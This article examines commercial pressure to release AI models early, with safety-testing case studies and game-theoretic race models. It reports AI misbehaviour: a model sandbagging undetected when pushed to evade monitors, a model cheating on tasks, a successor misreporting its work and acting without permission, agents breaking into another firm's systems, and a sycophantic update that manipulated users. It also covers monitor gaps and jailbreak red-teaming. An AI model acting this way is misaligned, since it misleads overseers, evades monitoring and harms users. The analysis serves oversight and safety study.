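# Commercial pressure to release AI systems too early, and the engineer's duty to resist it

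## What counts as releasing an AI system too early, and who decides?

A company releases an AI system too early when it makes the system available before completing the testing or safeguards that the system's known risks call for. Commercial pressure to do this can come from a rival about to launch, investors who expect growth, customers ready to pay, or a release date the company has already announced. The engineers who build and test a system are often the first to know that it is not ready, so the subject also includes what they ought to do when they see a premature release coming. Much of the discussion concerns laboratories, meaning the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

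To judge whether a release came too early, one has to know what normally comes before it.

### From training to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described its preparations at some length. Nearly all the public detail comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check much of it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, like other laboratories' safety frameworks, is a written policy on which risks require which safeguards before the company trains or releases a model. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In computer security, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human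 help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August, while some of Astra's training was still going on, that the model might be at that level.

Pre-release evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves before it becomes available, then had to settle the matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The evaluators distrusted the score because Astra might have met those flaws in its training data, so they built a second test from flaws disclosed in recent months. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real web browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that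 Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Breaking the public version took another 12 hours. Follow-up of this kind is easy to cut when a launch is days away, but without it the evaluators would have had only a score they did not trust and an attack on a browser with fewer protections than the public version.

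Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, has no natural end. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. The company added fixes and was still testing them when it published the system card. One part of the automated attack work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Every fix calls for another round of attacks, and when the launch date is fixed, the time left determines how many rounds testers can run.

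Safety engineers built Astra's protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. The people who build such a system also know its gaps best. This monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can happen before it steps in, and it cannot pause work automatically on some of the interfaces that outside developers use. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test these protections.

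A system card is the document a laboratory publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. OpenAI published Astra's on launch day, so outside readers could not use it to object before the release. The card reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and that, in tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected. On 22 September OpenAI corrected the card's scores for Astra on a health test, which it had configured wrongly.

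OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, received a fuller internal report on the safeguards than the public card provides. The group makes a recommendation that senior leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who ran the tests can therefore shape what the decision-makers read, but executives who are also responsible for revenue make the decision. If the tests finish just before the planned release date, the advisory group has little time to question them.

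OpenAI then released the model in stages. A limited set of organisations got access on the first day, and paying subscribers and outside developers got it over the following days. The most advanced cybersecurity functions went first to a small group of testers. Releasing a system in stages and correcting the faults found in use is called iterative deployment. It works only if each stage lasts long enough for faults to appear, and a few days is a short time for that.

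Engineers hold real authority only during monitoring. At OpenAI, a serious alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This authority covers training runs and tests in progress, but leadership decides whether to launch.

### What outside testers know

Laboratories also give some outside organisations early access to their models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers say they get days where they once had weeks, and share a single connection with usage caps they quickly reach. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists much shorter periods, though an AI model compiled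 most of the list and miclchen only spot-checked it. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, declined to give any formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long. OpenAI has also given outside testers as little as a week.

More time would not have solved every problem, because an evaluation can finish on schedule and still leave the people who decide with a judgement call. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours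 when it counted as success, and 71 hours when those attempts were left out (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours). METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still judged, partly from other scores that OpenAI shared, that the model fell short of the Critical level for AI self-improvement.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions based on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers accept short testing periods and limited access because companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

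In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would carry out assessments inside the company. Better access should help assessors learn more, but it doesn't by itself give them a vote on a release.

### Forms of commercial pressure

The most obvious commercial pressure is revenue, since a company earns nothing from a finished model that nobody can buy. Pressure from rivals can also affect a company's safety rules. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There is a case for such a clause, because one company's restraint does less good when a rival has already released a dangerous system. But the clause also allows the least careful competitor to lower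 the standard for everyone else.

Investors add to the pressure to release early. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were strong enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies could end up releasing models on different timelines just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

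Pressure to meet a planned release date does not prove that a system was released too early, because a company can still cancel the release, even at an awkward time. OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that the company had cancelled the release because the model did not meet its safety standards. According to 鲍, in *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Chinese account of The Wall Street Journal's reporting, the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done, and that it continued with tasks without permission.

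### Premature, or merely unlucky?

In the definition, "known" covers what people at the company knew, or had test results to show, when they approved the release. If a system later does harm in a way nobody had reason to test for, that is a bad outcome, but it does not make the release premature. If OpenAI had shipped GPT-6.1 Astra in October with the faults Jain described, the release would have been premature even if no user had come to harm.

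The developer's own test plan is a useful standard because the company wrote it before the deadline was close. Skipping a planned test is a warning sign, but the reason matters. While preparing Astra, OpenAI retired a biology test in which models had to pick out the one protein that would bind to a target. The models were not supposed to know how many of the candidates worked, but some early versions inferred it from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". Dropping a flawed test like this is good practice, whereas the definition is meant to cover dropping a sound test to meet a launch date.

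A company can also complete its whole plan and still release too early, if the plan is less thorough than the risk requires. Most real disagreement will be about such cases, and Astra is an example. OpenAI knew before launch that the model could sometimes evade its monitors, and wrote that the finding showed the need for ways of checking alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. A critic could reply that, because the risk was known, those methods should have existed before launch. OpenAI's answer is that the failures appeared mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the model it replaced. The definition does not settle that dispute, but it does show that the two sides disagree about what the risk requires. At present, the company that wants to launch is usually the first to decide that.

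### Use inside the company

AI laboratories often make a model available to their own staff months before anyone else can use it. The staff give it real work, access to company systems and sometimes a route to the internet. During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

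Internal use can also reveal faults that testing missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI gave to a few staff. The model behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. On that account, the first internal release was unlucky rather than premature, but restoring access without the new tests would have been premature because OpenAI knew about the risk by then.

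OpenAI has since changed its rules to match. Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and access was then restricted for a period. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by attempting tasks. Practice elsewhere has varied. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, one company said that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment.

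Commercial pressure affects internal models even without a launch date. A strong internal model speeds up the company's own research, so withdrawing it slows the company relative to competitors. thezvi quoted an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, who took it as a good sign for safety that the company had pulled "a well loved system" for more testing even though this meant slower internal progress. Running safeguards also takes computing power. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the models being monitored.

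### The engineer, and what an engineer can do

"Engineer" here covers the researchers who train a model, the evaluators who test it, the software engineers who turn it into a product and the safety engineers who build its safeguards. Most hold no engineering licence. They all learn of a system's faults early, but usually have no authority over its release. An engineer who thinks a release is premature can respond in several ways, listed here roughly in order of how much the engineer stands to lose.

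1. Recording an objection: putting a dated statement of the concern into a document that the company will keep, such as the test report or the minutes of the approval meeting. It forces nobody to act, but it makes it hard for anyone to claim later that they did not know.
2. Escalation: taking the concern to higher levels inside the organisation. At OpenAI that could mean going from a manager to the Safety Advisory Group, then to senior leadership and the board's committee.
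3. Refusal: declining to sign a statement that the system is ready, or to do work that the release needs. The employer may treat this as misconduct, and may simply give the task to someone else.
4. Whistleblowing: disclosing a danger or wrong, without the employer's approval, to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator. The engineer risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit over confidential information.
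5. Resignation: leaving the job. The engineer gives up the salary and also loses access to the test results and to the colleagues who might have listened.

The order is only approximate. Someone with three job offers may lose less by resigning than by reporting the company and staying. The effect of an objection also depends on when it is made. In the test report, it can change the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but after launch it mostly helps whoever investigates later. Escalation takes time because each level has to read the evidence and reply. If the last tests finish two days before launch, there may be no time to escalate, leaving the engineer to choose between putting a note in the file and one of the responses with more serious personal consequences.

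## Does competition lead developers to cut safety work?

Engineers will face rushed release decisions more often if competition gives their employers an incentive to shorten testing. Economists and AI researchers have mostly studied this incentive with race models, simplified mathematical descriptions of developers competing to finish first. These models show when a developer would benefit from cutting safety work, but not whether real companies do so, and the experimental evidence is still limited.

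### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

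A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by being careless when µ is small, but usually not when µ is large.

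Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ is at least en. Adding teams lowers safety because each team then has a smaller chance of winning, and so loses less by making its own victory dangerous.

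What the teams know about each other also matters. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because some teams learn that they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety. When all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety if the second team is close behind, but can be careful if it has a long lead. Ignorance is always the safest of the three cases, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and µ is small.

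Adding teams raises the risk in nearly every version of the model. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The model leaves out much that could restrain a company. In the model, each team chooses once and the first AI determines the whole outcome, but real companies sell products for years, watch one another and can change course.

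### A two-company example

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, or both cut safety work, each has a 50% chance of winning. A company that cuts safety work while its rival is careful has an 80% chance. The winner then has a 5% chance of losing the prize to a disaster if it was careful, and a 20% chance if it cut safety work. These numbers are illustrative.

If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If one cuts safety, it can expect 0.8 × 0.80 × 100 = 64, which leaves its careful rival with 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19. If both cut, each can expect 0.5 × 0.80 × 100 = 40. One company's expected payoffs are therefore:

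| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| Company cuts safety | 64 | 40 |

Cutting safety work gives a company the higher payoff in both columns, so each company cuts it whatever it expects the other to do. Each ends up with 40, although each would have had 47.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both companies judge the risk correctly. The chance of disaster rises from 5% to 20%, and the payoffs don't include the harm to everyone else.

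A company gains 16.5 by cutting safety work if its rival is careful and 21 if its rival is careless, so a guaranteed penalty above 21 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. If the company expects to escape the penalty three times out of four, the penalty must exceed 84 to have the same effect.

When the penalty is between 16.5 and 21, the outcome depends on whether the companies trust each other to be careful. With a penalty of 18, for example, a company does better by being careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds.

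The dilemma also depends on how much faster a company can move by cutting safety work. If being the only one to cut raised a company's chance of winning only to 0.55, cutting would yield 44 against a careful rival, less than the 47.5 from being careful. Against a careless rival, being careful would yield 42.75 and cutting 40. Neither company would then have a reason to cut. A race therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to drop tests that take months than tests that take an afternoon.

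### What happened when people played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game for money. They recruited 471 people online; 340 completed the experiment, and the main regressions use the decisions of 338. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

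In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

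Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players' expected earnings depend heavily on the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 units each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 6.8 if it is 90%.

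Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected that a player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved, and players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a comparison of players' averages, but not in regressions that controlled for players' characteristics.

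After seeing these results, the researchers explored whether the course of the race better explained players' choices. The clearest pattern was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just done so. This link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout. In that analysis, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

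The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe in the next round, but this result was significant only when the regression included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). After the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

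Even stronger results from this game would leave the main question open. Every participant had a rival, and the researchers varied only the size of the risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have played more safely without competition. The participants were also individuals with two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake. A company's release decision passes through many people, including engineers who may object, and the company has a reputation to protect for years. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI failure can hurt people who had no say in it.

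In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the game with AI language models playing up to five competing companies. The models played so differently from one another that adding companies had no single effect. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race, and relabeling the two choices could change how it played. Simulated races like these are poor evidence about companies, even if the models choose Unsafe about as often as people do overall.

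### Why racing can persist when both companies would prefer to slow down

In the two-company example, each company chooses once and cannot react to the other. If companies can watch each other, one might slow down in the hope that its rival will do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied when that hope is reasonable. In their model, two firms race towards a possible disaster and each decides when to stop for good. If both know that the other is rational and each sees at once when the other stops, they will not race forever. If each learns that the other has stopped only after a long delay, they may race forever, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

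Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger rises when companies know how capable their rivals are, because each company can then judge how much risk it must take to win. Fudenberg and Koh found that a different kind of knowledge helps companies to stop, because a company that knows a rival has stopped has a reason to stop as well.

In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. As the gap widens, this risk usually grows and never falls. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

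The result depends on how dangerous a race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot both keep to the speed of safety research for good.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other, as it does in the two-company example when the penalty lies between 16.5 and 21.
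- Above (1 − g)α, firms can keep a safe pace, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

The lower threshold comes from what a firm can gain by racing while its rival holds back. The leader's capability alone determines the risk, so that firm faces the same risk as if both were racing and earns at least as much. If a firm is better off when both race than when both hold back, no promise or threat from its rival can sustain restraint. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make restraint easier to sustain.

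These firms count only their own lost profits, so they could keep racing even when the risk is far too large for the public, which bears the losses the firms leave out.

Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. To account for internal use before release, Fudenberg and Koh added a delay to their model between developing a capability and deploying it where a rival can see it. A firm that secretly races during this delay builds a lead before its rival can respond, and the longer the delay, the larger the lead. When the danger is low, firms cannot sustain restraint however short the delay, and when it is high, they can sustain it even with a long one. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough.

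This is an argument for placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, as OpenAI has agreed to do, since evaluators could reveal a breach before the model is released. But they can do so only if they are allowed to tell other companies or the public what they have seen. The confidentiality terms under which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol show that access alone does not guarantee this permission.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition?

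Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled how rivalry affects the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each laboratory may use to make models more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the risk to about 6%. Gan chose the rule that would best serve the laboratories' joint interests, so as a group they would gain from going more slowly.

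Two forces keep them from doing so. A faster laboratory has a better chance of winning commercial leadership, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when a different laboratory wins. A laboratory also ignores the harm its speed could do to its rivals' businesses, so it counts only a third of the danger it adds for the industry. Gan calculated how much one more month of delay must cut the cumulative hazard (a running total of the monthly danger) before a laboratory would accept it. The required cut is 0.083 for a racing laboratory, about 0.075 of which comes from the contest for leadership, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule.

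The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is harder to determine, because each force magnifies the other. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the risk from racing and the risk under the common rule. Removing it after the other force closes 39%, for an average of 65%. When Gan assumed that racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average fell to 44%.

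If one laboratory adopts the slow pace, the risk falls, but much less than it would under a rule for all three. The laboratory's rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve.

Gan also considered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model the laboratories keep racing. Even if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 53.6%, partly because the laboratories would respond by racing faster.

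The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of what competition does today. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of competition in the model to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it offers no independent evidence that competition is that strong.

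### When the market rewards safety

Competition can also make companies more careful, for several reasons given in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). Customers who want safe products pay less for unsafe ones or buy elsewhere. A failure damages a company's reputation, may lead to lawsuits and can bring stricter regulation for the whole industry. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because customers, courts and regulators make failures expensive enough to deter companies from neglecting safety.

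In the two-company example, these costs work like the penalty. If cutting safety costs a company more than 21 in lost sales, for instance, it will be careful even against a careless rival. Being first may also be worth less than it is in the race models, because later entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and know more about what customers want. Askell and colleagues accepted that being first in AI might bring little or no advantage, but they were describing a pessimistic case in which the advantage is at least moderate.

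The market rewards safety only if customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A business that uses an AI coding assistant will soon notice if it deletes files or lies about having finished a task, but has almost no way of judging whether the model would help a stranger attack a power grid. Waiting for failures to show which products are unsafe may be tolerable when the failures are small and frequent, but not when the first could be catastrophic. A developer will also spend too little on safety if it wrongly believes its system is harmless.

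Market pressure to be safe also depends on the company suffering from the harm it causes. A customer who suffers from a fault can leave, but many people whom an AI system might harm never bought it. Courts can make the company pay for some of this damage. In the example, suppose that a winner who causes a disaster must pay damages as well as losing the prize. Against a careless rival, a company that also cuts safety has a 10% chance of winning and then causing a disaster, compared with 1% if it is careful. Damages would therefore have to exceed 233, more than twice the value of the prize, before care became the better choice. Damages that large are less of a deterrent to a company that cannot pay them in full. Askell and colleagues likewise noted that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic losses beyond their ability to pay.

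Reputation restrains a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. But if a single system could put its owner far ahead of everyone else, the market and the courts might respond too late to deter the owner from cutting safety work. Regulation can fill some of these gaps, but regulators need to understand the technology, and companies may move to countries with weaker rules.

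Market incentives should therefore work best for faults that paying customers notice quickly, and worst for rare, severe harms to outsiders. The laboratories have long known about the second problem. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which announced the work by Askell and colleagues, warned that competitive pressure could cause AI companies to invest too little in safety.

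Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make this easier, four of which correspond to entries in the table of payoffs. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain a lot when all are careful, lose a lot when none are, lose little if they are careful and a rival cheats, and gain little if they cheat themselves. The fifth condition is that they trust each other to keep their word.

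Other industries have tried such cooperation with mixed results. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical companies set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues reported that observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. They suggested this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions, while the chemical programme lacked such oversight.

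## What do the known cases at AI laboratories show?

Outsiders have to judge whether a laboratory cut safety work on a particular release mostly from what the company publishes and what its staff tell reporters. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, perhaps because its rivals are more careful or because their staff talk to reporters less.

### GPT-4o and the one-week review

OpenAI had its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework with GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. The framework called for human evaluators, including trained biologists, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough. The Sun Journal reported that testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

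Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pushed to speed up the new catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4 Omni to meet a launch date that the company's leadership had set. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

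techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi* reports two answers that OpenAI gave the Post. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety. A second, unnamed representative acknowledged that the company had squeezed the review into one week and said it was rethinking its approach. Both answers can be true if the testers ran every planned test, but quickly. However, Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) pointed out that the company had promised the White House it would hold the testing of new versions to the highest safety standards.

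Some of the testing took place outside that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes red-teaming by more than 100 outsiders, who spoke 45 languages between them and began work in early March, about two months before the launch. They continued until late June, so part of their work came too late to affect the decision to launch. Some of the snapshots of the model they tested were from before OpenAI had finished its safeguards. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

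A company representative confirmed that the testing took a single week, which is good evidence that OpenAI shortened the framework's tests to meet a date. The evidence that the model was unsafe to release is much weaker. Many of the employees who disliked the rush expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The party invitations prove little on their own, since companies plan launches ahead and can cancel a party. They do suggest that leadership took a good result for granted, which would make a bad result two days before the launch less likely to stop it.

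Jan Leike, an OpenAI executive, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat". His complaint was about the company's priorities in general, so it supports the sources' description of OpenAI but does not confirm what happened that week.

The speed of the GPT-4o review has also become an issue in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged, among other things, that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to get ahead of Google. In November several other families filed suits with similar allegations. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. The claims in these complaints are unproven, so they are not further evidence that the testing was rushed. A lawsuit can, however, force a company to hand over internal records that reporters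 could not obtain.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time again. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, cites eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models and that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI was then preparing o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4 had been tested for six months before its release in 2023.

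This time, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said the reason was that OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One person testing the models at the time called the shorter schedule "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," a quotation repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

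Critics also objected that some tests ran on earlier checkpoints, versions of a model saved before its training ends, so the testers had not examined the version the public received. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models.

Automation answers part of the complaint. A laboratory that already has automatic tests can run them on a new model in a day, whereas the first team to test such a model has to invent them. The comparison with GPT-4 therefore exaggerates how much testing OpenAI gave up. But automation helps least when a result looks wrong and somebody has to find out why. However fast the standard tests run, a few days leave little time for follow-up such as the second hacking test needed after GPT-6 Astra's perfect score.

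OpenAI revised its safety framework within a week of the Financial Times report. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the new version contained the clause about rivals' releases. The clause shows that OpenAI was prepared, as a matter of policy, to let a competitor's release affect its own, but it does not confirm what the eight sources said about o3.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published one some weeks later. It said this was because the first release was experimental. A group of British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, which Google denied. The delay is easy to verify, but it doesn't show how well Google tested the model. A company can test a model thoroughly and write up the results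 afterwards, or publish a card on launch day that reports thin testing. Without a card, the public couldn't tell which had happened while the model was coming into use.

Like OpenAI's testers a year earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had only days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented premature release is a fairly small one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, the company published its own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

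OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

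The update then went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results.
- Safety evaluations checked mainly whether a malicious user could get the model to cause harm, along with its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
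- Experienced model designers spent time talking to the new version, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the evaluations OpenAI ran before deployment measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

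The update now had good scores and users liked it, but a few experts were uneasy. The company released it because users had responded well, and wrote in the review that "unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

OpenAI staff watched the early reactions for two days. By Sunday 27 April they could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

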